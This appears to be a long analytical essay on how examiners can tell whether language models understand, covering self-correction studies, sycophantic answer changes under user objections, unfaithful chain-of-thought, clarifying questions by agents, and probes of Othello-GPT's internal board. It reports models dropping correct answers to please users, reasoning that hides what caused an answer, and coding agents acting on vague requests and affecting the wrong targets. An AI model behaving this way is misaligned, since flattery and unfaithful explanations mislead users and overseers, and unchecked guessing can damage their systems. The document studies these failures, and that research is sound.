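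60 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.8 = 50 right answers

60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.8 = 86 right answers

These are upper limits, because the new answers may be wrong too. The model that ends with 50 usually drops its answer when someone doubts it. When it does, the likelihood ratio for that answer having been wrong is only 80/70, or about 1.1, compared with 80/10, or 8, for the other model.

An examiner who challenged only the 40 wrong answers couldn't have told these models apart. In a fair test, the examiner therefore has to challenge right answers as often as wrong ones, and in the same words. This matters most for yes-or-no questions, where a model that reversed its answer every time it was challenged would correct all its errors.

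A model's answer can also change by chance. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and two attempts are independent, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So a model that answers again without checking anything should change about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Good evidence of correction requires clearly more changes from wrong to right.

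### Self-checking before and after reinforcement learning

Early tests of self-correction gave poor results. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve, and sometimes got worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 to work out when self-correction succeeds. Chen, Su and colleagues summarise both papers and add that when it does succeed, the feedback usually comes from outside the model, such as from a tool or from running code. In the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". Saadat and Nemzer report in *Certainty robustness* (2026) that the models frequently changed their answers and often ended up less accurate.

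Developers then began to train models in ways that encourage correction. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that a method called SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves over several turns. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, learned to reason at length largely from rewards for correct answers. Its developers highlighted passages in which it wrote "Wait" and began to re-evaluate its steps, and many readers took these as signs of insight.

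Better models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 got 66% of a set of maths problems right and repaired 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model got 94% right and repaired 16.7%. Each model attempted 500 problems, so the DeepSeek model repaired only about 5 of 30 errors, and the gap may be due to chance. A real gap would be plausible too, because the few errors a strong model still makes are probably the hardest to spot.

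### When a user objects

Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. They challenged every answer, right or wrong, once with "Are you sure?" and separately with "You are wrong!":

| Model | "Are you sure?": repaired | "Are you sure?": spoiled | "You are wrong!": repaired | "You are wrong!": spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 | 2 of 169 | 11 of 31 | 14 of 169 |
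| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 | 72 of 133 | 11 of 67 | 30 of 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 | 9 of 131 | 11 of 69 | 93 of 131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 | 6 of 73 | 18 of 127 | 14 of 73 |

The table is good evidence that two of the models gave up right answers when challenged, but weak evidence that any of them corrected itself. GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its right answers after being asked "Are you sure?". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady under that question but dropped 71% of its right answers when the user contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers in both cases. It corrected seven wrong answers and spoiled two right ones, but these numbers are too small to rule out chance. Claude corrected ten and spoiled nine, which is what we would expect if it had just answered again.

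The rates seem to depend on the questions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 dropped only 4 of 20 correct answers after being asked "Are you sure?" At the larger study's rate, it would have dropped 10 or 11.

Changing an answer when someone objects can be reasonable. *Who Flips?* (2026) observes that a remark like "I think you're wrong" conveys disagreement as much as evidence. Still, disagreement from someone who knows the subject is a reason to think again. A student who changes her answer when a professor objects may understand the subject well but be too modest. Training can also make a model more deferential without changing what it knows about mathematics, because human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

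Whether a model checks anything before it changes its answer is useful evidence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven recent models, with and without the user's objection, so that they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, the wording of the objection made a large difference. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when a user took the opposite side fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed cautious doubt.

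Six of the models also did a task with right answers. They tracked two counters through many rounds of a small program and judged whether one had passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by calculating. Under four of the six polite objections, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. After an opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

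Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones in response to the same objection. In one case it wrote that it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong number. A simple count of changed answers would hide the difference between the two models. Both ran without extended reasoning, so they might do better with it.

### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated whether models leave errors standing because they can't recognise them or because they don't look. Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model politely corrects this. In the other, the statement that the answer is 3 stands in the model's own reply. The model can continue from there, but it often just stops. Tsui measures the difference as

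blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error ÷ accuracy after user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's text, but only 28% of the same errors in its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word may suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the error, so the models already had what they needed to find it. With extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors, which rose to 79% when Tsui added "Wait". With extended reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89%. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot.

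Some of the gap probably comes from the position of the error. A reply usually ends after stating its answer, so a model continuing from that point tends to stop, whereas a model that has just received a message has to write something. "Wait" may help mainly by preventing the model from stopping. The models also hadn't made the planted errors themselves. When Tsui took real errors that models had made and missed, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So the 64.5% applies to planted errors, and the models missed most of their real errors both in their own replies and in a user's message.

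Chen, Su and colleagues found a similar effect with false claims such as 5 × 16 = 96. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's earlier reasoning. In the other conditions, they added a second copy, labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the claim 40% of the time in the baseline and 90% of the time when the copy was labelled as a user message. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the label, because the baseline had no second copy. In the one model they checked, part of the gain came from merely setting the claim apart from the rest of the text. Each setting also had only 30 trials.

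Chen, Su and colleagues noticed that models often reached the right final answer even when they didn't correct the false claim. A model that doesn't mention an error may therefore have worked around it.

### Errors that models recognise afterwards

In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou reported a larger gap between what models can recognise and what they do in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They gave models 300 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In every problem the conclusion followed from the premises, and the model had to write a proof that a computer could check. A typical line of a proof states that one formula follows from up to five others.

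The best models made glaring mistakes. GPT-5.2 concluded A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like hearing that it is Saturday or Sunday and concluding that it is Sunday. Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded A4 from "if A4 then A10" and A10.

The researchers picked one bad step from each proof that contained a logical error, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models they tested rejected every one of their own bad steps. The models also rated the question as easy, averaging between 1.15 and 1.74 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5. The number of proofs with a logical error ranged from 58 of 300 (19%) for GPT-5.2 to 161 (54%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance that a GPT-5.2 proof contradicts the model's own judgements at nearly 40%, but they took that figure from an index with a logarithmic scale, and the actual share of proofs is 19%.

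The models saw only invalid steps in this part of the study, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. But the models also gave counterexamples, such as A16 true and A15 false, and a valid step has no counterexample.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a competent mathematician wouldn't make such blunders, and that a beginner who made them would make them consistently. They didn't test any people, and the contrast is probably too sharp. Good writers sometimes type "their" for "there", and a good accountant may copy a figure from the wrong row. Both will see the mistake at once if shown the line, and we don't conclude that they lack the skill. Linguists call this the difference between competence and performance. A system that didn't understand "or" would presumably accept the bad step when shown it alone, so the perfect scores are strong evidence that the models had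 the competence.

The error rates fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-5.2 made at least 138 logical errors in roughly 15,000 lines of proof, or a little under 1%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3%, which would be very high for a mathematician. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a long task has many steps where even a rare slip can occur.

Some of the bad steps may instead have been bluffs. A student who can't find a proof may write "it follows that" before a step she can't justify, and she too will admit that it doesn't follow if her teacher asks. Some of the problems were clearly too hard for the models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave up openly, and GPT-5.2 claimed that one of the conclusions didn't follow from its premises. A bluff would mean that the model understands "or" but not how to prove the theorem. Running each problem several times could help distinguish slips from bluffs, since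 slips should occur in different places each time, while bluffs should recur at the step the model can't prove.

If most of the errors are slips, how much they matter depends on the account of understanding. On an ability-based account, a language model can understand the rules of logic well in single steps and less well across a long proof. On Freeborn's model-based account, reliable use is part of understanding, so the slips count directly against the language model's understanding. But a language model that gets 1% of lines wrong is far more reliable than the student who has Newton's law in his brain and keeps misapplying it.

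### Checking as a trained habit

A critic can object that "wait, let me check" is just another phrase models have learned to produce. The phrase clearly does come from training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However" in the data developers use to train models after the first stage. The typical example had none in several ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from a collection of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

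Where a habit of checking came from doesn't settle whether it works, since people also learn to check their sums because a teacher made them. More than 98% of the 5,306 training examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it can't simply have learned a list of corrections. It seems to have learned when to check for errors, and then used mathematics it had already learned to correct them.

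d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical. They analysed over a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly from small models, and found a change of approach in about 6% of them. For the smallest model, answers were right 2.6% of the time with such a change and 16.4% without. This exaggerates the difference, because the changes were most common in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. In maths alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. They conclude that the changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for correcting it.

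But a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly, just as people are more likely to see a doctor when they're ill. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also compared attempts at the same problem, which controls for the problem's difficulty but not for how well each attempt was going. *AhaPro* (2026) found an average of 0.53 such moments per picture puzzle, 0.32 per problem from a 2024 maths competition and 0.03 per problem from a standard maths benchmark, so models seem to reconsider more on some kinds of problem than on others.

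In a more informative test, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro made the small model try again after a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Across 320,000 maths answers, the second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The two numbers would have been about equal if the model had simply made a fresh attempt, so reconsidering did some good. The checking was still unreliable, since the model changed about 23% of its originally right answers to wrong ones.

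An examiner can test whether a model is checking its reasoning or just revising out of habit by giving it both sound and faulty reasoning. She could take passages of the model's working, plant an error in half of them, and add "Wait" to all of them. If "Wait" only triggers a habit, the model should revise the sound passages about as often as the faulty ones. If the model is checking its reasoning, it should mostly revise the faulty passages, changing the wrong step and everything that depended on it. The problems should follow a rule invented for the test, so that the model can't rely on familiar corrections. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a related design, which disturbs a model's reasoning with anything from a harmless paraphrase to an invented fact and then lets the model continue.

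Huang and Zhang came close to this experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They replaced its answer with a full calculation that was either correct or wrong in one round, and then had a user object. With one wording of the objection, the model corrected 57% of the faulty calculations and abandoned 6% of the correct ones. With another, the figures were 38% and 4%. If the model were simply giving way to objections, it would have changed both kinds of calculation equally often. The difference is the best evidence of real checking in these studies, but it comes from one model on one kind of arithmetic, and on new problems it was no longer clear that the model was less likely to abandon an answer when the calculation was correct.

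### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model may write that it has found a mistake when something else caused its answer to change. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint in the question, such as a suggested wrong answer, could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) recounts the same finding for reasoning models by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), whose tests showed that these models only sometimes mention the hints that influenced them.

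Faithfulness is difficult to measure. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and also asked for answers without reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used the second method on four newer models and counted reasoning as faithful only if it changed the answer. This measure is crude, because someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out honest working. One result also looks like an error. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta collected five pieces of reasoning per question instead of one, even though the method for producing and testing each piece was the same.

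*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports cases, mainly from one family of models, in which a model under pressure from a user changed its final answer to a wrong one while its written reasoning stayed correct. These models could still work out the right answer, so counting only their final answers would underestimate what they understood.

The word "wait" is also an unreliable sign of self-correction. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates cases where it comes before a jump in the probability of the answer from cases where it comes after, when the model has usually reached its solution and is only confirming it. Stated confidence is not much more reliable. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5 and in correct reasoning at 4.87. Signals inside the models separated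 the two much better.

Examiners can still use self-correction as evidence if they judge it by which answers change and don't rely on the model's explanation. A model that repairs faulty steps and leaves sound ones alone must be distinguishing between them somehow. But a model that writes "I forgot to carry" may have changed its answer because the user sounded annoyed, which examiners can check by repeating the request in a neutral tone.

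## Requests for clarification as evidence

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table at Rossi's for Friday, and the town has two restaurants called Rossi's. An assistant that books the right one may have worked out which one the person meant, or it may have taken the first search result. If it asks "The one by the station or the one at the harbour?", it has probably noticed that the request fits both restaurants and that the difference matters, since that question would be hard to ask by luck. "Could you tell me more?" is much weaker evidence of understanding, because it fits any request.

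### How people repair misunderstandings

In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversation as joint work in which speaker and listener keep checking that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. A listener may accept a vague anecdote without question but will repeat a telephone number digit by digit to check it.

In a 2015 study of recorded everyday conversations in 12 languages, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found that someone asked for clarification about once every 1.4 minutes. A listener might say "Huh?", ask "Who?", or offer a guess such as "You mean Anna?". People tended to choose the most specific request they could. From "Huh?", the speaker learns only that something went wrong, while "You mean Anna?" shows that the listener followed everything except one name.

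The same difference appears in an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026). A user asked for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked for more context, the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained to ask better questions asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

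Early chatbots rarely asked either kind of question. In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models write the next turn in human conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion. The models' turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to include a clarifying question or another check on shared understanding. In a 2025 follow-up that used records of people talking to chatbots, the models were a third as likely as the people to ask for clarification. The second comparison is less fair, because the people were asking for help and the models were providing it, and those roles lead to different questions.

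### A Turing test with the roles reversed

Damassino (2019), in *The Questioning Turing Test*, proposes a version of Turing's game in which the hidden player asks questions to find something out and the judge answers them. The judge decides whether the player seems human, as in the original game, but the test also scores whether the player succeeds and how few questions it needs. People take the test too, and the machine's scores count only in comparison with theirs.

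Counting questions makes sense because a well-chosen question rules out many possibilities at once. A player who has to identify one of 1,000 people can do it with ten yes-or-no questions if each one halves the candidates, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Guessing names one at a time would take about 500 questions on average, and an evasive program like ELIZA would never identify the person.

Damassino also argues that Block's machine would fail the test, because brute force alone isn't enough to ask questions successfully. But stored questions would work as well as stored answers if the programmers knew the subject of the enquiry in advance. For example, a game of twenty yes-or-no questions has only 2²⁰ − 1 (about a million) points at which the player must ask something.

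This test also differs from everyday clarification because the player's task from the start is to find something out. A person who wants a table at Rossi's doesn't warn the assistant that anything is unclear, so the assistant has to notice the problem and then decide whether it is worth asking about.

### When a question is worth asking

That decision has a simple rule. Suppose a request has two readings, and the likelier one has probability *p*. Acting on the right reading is worth 1 and acting on the wrong one is worth 0. Asking costs *c*, for the user's time and patience, and the reply settles the matter. Then

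value of answering at once = p

value of asking first = 1 − c

so asking pays when c < 1 − p. If a question costs 0.1 and the likelier reading has a probability of 60%, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.6, so the model should ask. At 95%, guessing is worth 0.95 and the question is a waste of the user's time.

Mistakes can also do harm. If the wrong reading costs *L* instead of nothing, asking pays when

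c < (1 − p) × (1 + L)

If *L* is 9, as it might be for deleting somebody's files, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 even at 95%, so a question with a penalty of 0.1 is well worth asking.

A reply may not settle the matter. If it does so with probability *q*, and a wrong guess again loses just the reward, asking is worthwhile when c < q × (1 − p). A vague question that works one time in five isn't worth asking when *c* is 0.1, even if *p* is 60%, because 0.2 × 0.4 is only 0.08.

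A model that follows this rule will ask about some requests and not others, so the number of questions it asks is poor evidence by itself. A model that asks about every request will catch all the unclear ones without distinguishing them from the clear ones. A lack of questions is also ambiguous, because a supporter can always excuse it by saying that questions burden the user. To prevent this, the examiner should tell the model beforehand how much each question will count against it. She should also give credit for an answer that covers both readings, such as the phone numbers of both restaurants, since that shows the model detected the ambiguity even though it didn't ask about it.

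### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested only whether models could choose the right question. Each problem had a definite answer until one necessary fact was removed, and models then chose from a list of questions. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model had to work out how many were left. The right question was how many she started with. The harder problems involved chains of rules about a character named Alice ("If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn") or the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks.

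OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question for 91% of the school maths problems, 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the block problems. Guessing would have scored far lower, since the block problems offered 46 options on average. Models hardly ever said "not sure" when given that option on the block problems. GPT-4o said it in 0.7% of cases, although about 42% of the problems couldn't be solved as stated.

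Li, Kim and Wang conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough for finding what is missing from it. Their evidence is stronger for block problems than for logic problems. GPT-4o chose the right question in only 27% of the logic problems whose complete version it could solve. But a logic problem counted as solved if the model got at least one complete version right, and each version had only two possible answers. With five versions, random guessing would pass this check 97% of the time, and the tiny model Gemma 2 2B passed it on 96% of the problems. A block problem requires a whole plan, which is much harder to guess, and an experimental Gemini model chose the right question in only 54% of the block problems it could solve.

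A plain search program that works backwards from the goal scored above 90% on every set. Someone must first translate the problem into variables and rules for it, and it could not handle the Rossi's example. Still, its success shows that a model could find the right question on a tidy problem through a mechanical search that few people would call understanding.

These models are old, but newer ones have a similar weakness in programming. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which lists the questions each incomplete task calls for. The models could ask up to five questions before writing the program. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the listed questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. GPT-5.5 asked few questions, but 59% of them matched the list. All the models used low reasoning effort, though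 *ClarifyCodeBench* reports that stronger reasoning doesn't consistently improve how models ask for clarification.

Fang and colleagues then had the same models search for possible questions in several rounds. About four rounds produced most of the listed questions, so the models could generate questions that they hadn't asked. The rounds also produced many useless questions, and the researchers needed a way to separate them from the useful ones.

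One good way to score a clarifying question is to test whether its answer would change what the program does. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers and then three programs for each answer. The software runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably give different results. Suppose a user wants a program that ranks players by score. Asking whether tied players share a rank would pass, because the answer changes the ranking, but asking what to name a variable would not. With this check and some others, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the questions on a reference list, and 50% of the questions it asked matched the list. Both figures depend on the list, because a sensible question missing from it counted as a mistake.

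### Clear and unclear requests to agents

An agent (a model that can take actions such as running commands or using a website) can do damage by guessing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine jobs involved in running software, such as deleting an old branch of code, and wrote 32 versions of each request. They named the exact branch in some versions and wrote only "the old one" in others. They kept the files and tools the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

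The agents often guessed. Of the runs in which they acted, they did only what the user intended in 68% when the request named its target exactly and in 9% when it was vaguest. Depending on the agent, it affected something it shouldn't have in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

Agents asked more often when the target was less clear, as the rule requires. Under the rule, they should also ask more when a mistake would do more harm, but there was little sign of this. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained system and in 64.0% when it concerned a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues suggest that danger alone doesn't give an agent a missing fact to ask about. That may be true, but an agent that was already unsure which branch to delete had a fact to ask about, and more reason to ask on a live system. The researchers had also switched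 off the usual requests for permission, which an agent could reasonably take as a hint not to interrupt.

Ji and colleagues used small or older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The latest figures for leading models come from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that use a web browser. The agents received each of 74 tasks once in its original, complete wording and four times in the words of a simulated user, such as a retired person who knows little about computers. The simulated users often left things out or added wishes of their own, and they answered the agents' questions.

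| Model | Asked, information tasks: original | Reworded | Asked, action tasks: original | Reworded | Questions about something omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 23% | 25% | 54% | 15% of 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8% | 12% | 28% | 49% | 27% of 122 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 2% | 17% | 31% | 42% of 65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 33% of 9 |

On information tasks, such as comparing products, GPT-6 Astra asked questions almost as often when the request was complete as when a simulated user had reworded it. On action tasks, such as sending an offer, it asked twice as often when the request had been reworded. Much of this increase probably came from following an instruction to check rather than from detecting which requests were unclear, because many of the simulated users had told the agent to let them review the result first. Across all nine models, agents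 asked a question in 78% of the cases with that instruction and in only 16% of the cases where the user told them to go ahead.

GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but the percentage of its questions that were about something the user had left out was among the lowest. Across all the models, 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. Some of the questions in the second group were probably reasonable, because it can be worth confirming a known price before spending someone's money.

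Li, Cao and colleagues also made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. Its average score hardly changed on the reworded requests (0.434 to 0.421) but fell on the original action tasks (0.583 to 0.472), mainly because the simulated user invented details. In a similar case from the main experiment, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. The agent failed all four times, although it had passed when it didn't ask. Asking about the year was sensible, so the failures reflect the simulated users more than the agent.

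Scores can also fail to show when an agent asks a good question. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop or find videos online for someone wearing a camera. One wearer asks for the sweets right next to a blue bag, but there is a packet of Trolli on its left and a box of Russell Stover on its right. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the wearer meant and bought the Trolli. Three other agents bought the Trolli without asking, and all four passed. In an audit of 78 successful runs on requests like this, in 69 the agent made its final choice while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. Some of these may have been reasonable guesses based on the likelier reading, but an agent that chose at random and happened to be right would also have passed.

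### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often don't give all their requirements at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Fifteen models did 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at once. They did almost as well as with the original when the same pieces arrived in a single message, so the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns, not from rewording it.

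The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the difference between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. As with slips in long proofs, this suggests that the models could usually do the task but did it unreliably. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a full answer too early, using assumptions in place of missing details, and then kept those assumptions even when the user contradicted them.

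Newer agents seem to cope better with information that arrives gradually, at least on simpler tasks. In *EgoUseBench*, six models averaged 64.2% when they had the whole video and every request at the start, and 63.4% when these arrived during the task. Agents still did worse when they finished too soon. On tasks where the wearer changed the request, GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 90% of the time if it was still working when the change came and 82% if it had already stopped. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 73% and 53%.

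In most of the tasks that DeepSeek lost in this way, it found a suitable new item but didn't remove the old one. Terra made the same mistake when a user asked for a video about repainting, and then for one that also covered preparing the surface. It saved the right video but kept the first one too. It had plainly understood the second request, but it hadn't worked out, or hadn't checked, whether the new video should replace the first. A person might also have kept both videos, and the user might not have minded.

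### Trained to answer and trained to ask

A model may not ask for clarification because its training rewarded answers. Human raters who compare two replies may prefer the one that looks finished. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that training on such preferences made models check shared understanding less often. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completed tasks has a similar effect, though they didn't measure it.

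How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the software that runs it. Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two programs for coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode. The model asked the user a question in 32% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. The weights were identical, so the difference can't come from what the model had learned. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it.

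Developers can also train a model to ask for clarification. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) did so on 86% of vague instructions, but that rate alone could mean only that it had learned to produce questions. The better evidence is that it correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions together. *CLEAT* also reports that models trained by different methods can ask at similar rates but differ considerably in how often they make the right decision. *ClarEval* (2026) discourages indiscriminate asking by penalising coding agents for every unnecessary turn they take to clarify a request. Most of the eleven agents it tested had no systematic way of seeking clarification.

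A fair test therefore needs pairs of requests that differ only in whether something is missing, and a check that the answer to each clarifying question would change the result. People should also take the test, since a busy engineer might also guess which branch was "the old one" instead of asking. Ji et al. and Fang et al. compare models only with one another.

The examiner should then check whether the model uses the reply. When agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked about a requirement the user had left out of an information task, they satisfied it in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the original request stated the same requirements. Bad replies from the simulated users may have caused some of the shortfall.

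To avoid that problem, the examiner can write the replies herself and change them between runs. If a model asks which Rossi's the user wants, she names the station branch in half the runs and the harbour branch in the other half. A model that asked out of habit might book the station branch either way. If the booking matches her reply, and the model doesn't ask when the town has only one Rossi's, then the question helped the model choose which branch to book.

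## What the model's internal workings add

Each test so far relies on what a model writes or does, but very different programs can produce the same behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high until it is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the discs played, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

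An examiner could expose this program by playing until a column filled up, but she would first have to suspect what it was doing. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, can suggest rival explanations she hasn't thought of and help her choose between them. A network is harder to read than LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs for falling objects. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know a language model's hardware, its arithmetic and the task they trained it on, but not what procedure its billions of weights carry out.

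### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether these contain some piece of information, researchers train a much simpler program, called a probe, to predict it from them. A linear probe answers "yes" if

w · x + b > 0

where x is the list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a learned constant b. If it is usually right on new inputs, the information is in the activations.

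A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. A shop's receipts may reveal which customers are vegetarian, but the till doesn't use that to add up the bill. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, let the network continue, and check whether its output changes to match.

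Probes can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a complicated probe might calculate something the network never did. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, therefore require that the probe be simple and that an equally simple probe couldn't get the same information straight from the network's input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world's geography, so finding such a map inside a language model may reveal more about the text than about the model.

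### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares played, such as C4, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

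To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate on games it had not been trained on was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the state of the board in the model's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares as black, white or empty. A more complicated probe misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. An untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so this gap suggests that the probe wasn't just computing the board from the moves itself. But training might have put the moves into a form that made this computation easier.

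Nanda and colleagues (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They guessed that the network, which predicts moves for both players, might record discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these categories were almost perfectly accurate.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked the result against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. This baseline is useful because a list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, so a probe can get many squares right without information about colour changes. The linear probe reached 99% accuracy and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

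The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Both teams edited a disc in the network's internal board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, although the transcript hadn't changed. Editing information that the network didn't use would not have changed its predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Freeborn treats the board as the kind of internal model that his account of understanding requires.

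Interventions can also reveal similarities that probes understate. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of Othello. For one pair of versions, the patterns representing the two boards were only moderately similar. Yet edits based on the first version's patterns changed the network's moves in the second about as well as edits based on the second version's own patterns.

### A street map that could not exist

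Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. A network trained on shortest routes did well at first. Almost all its turns were legal, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

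The researchers then took pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both routes must have the same legal continuations, because the streets don't depend on how a driver arrived. The network scored 0.10 on this test, where a perfect score is 1. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so if the test routes were similar, roughly a third of them would have contained a replacement. The network therefore seems to have failed on nearly every route that contained one.

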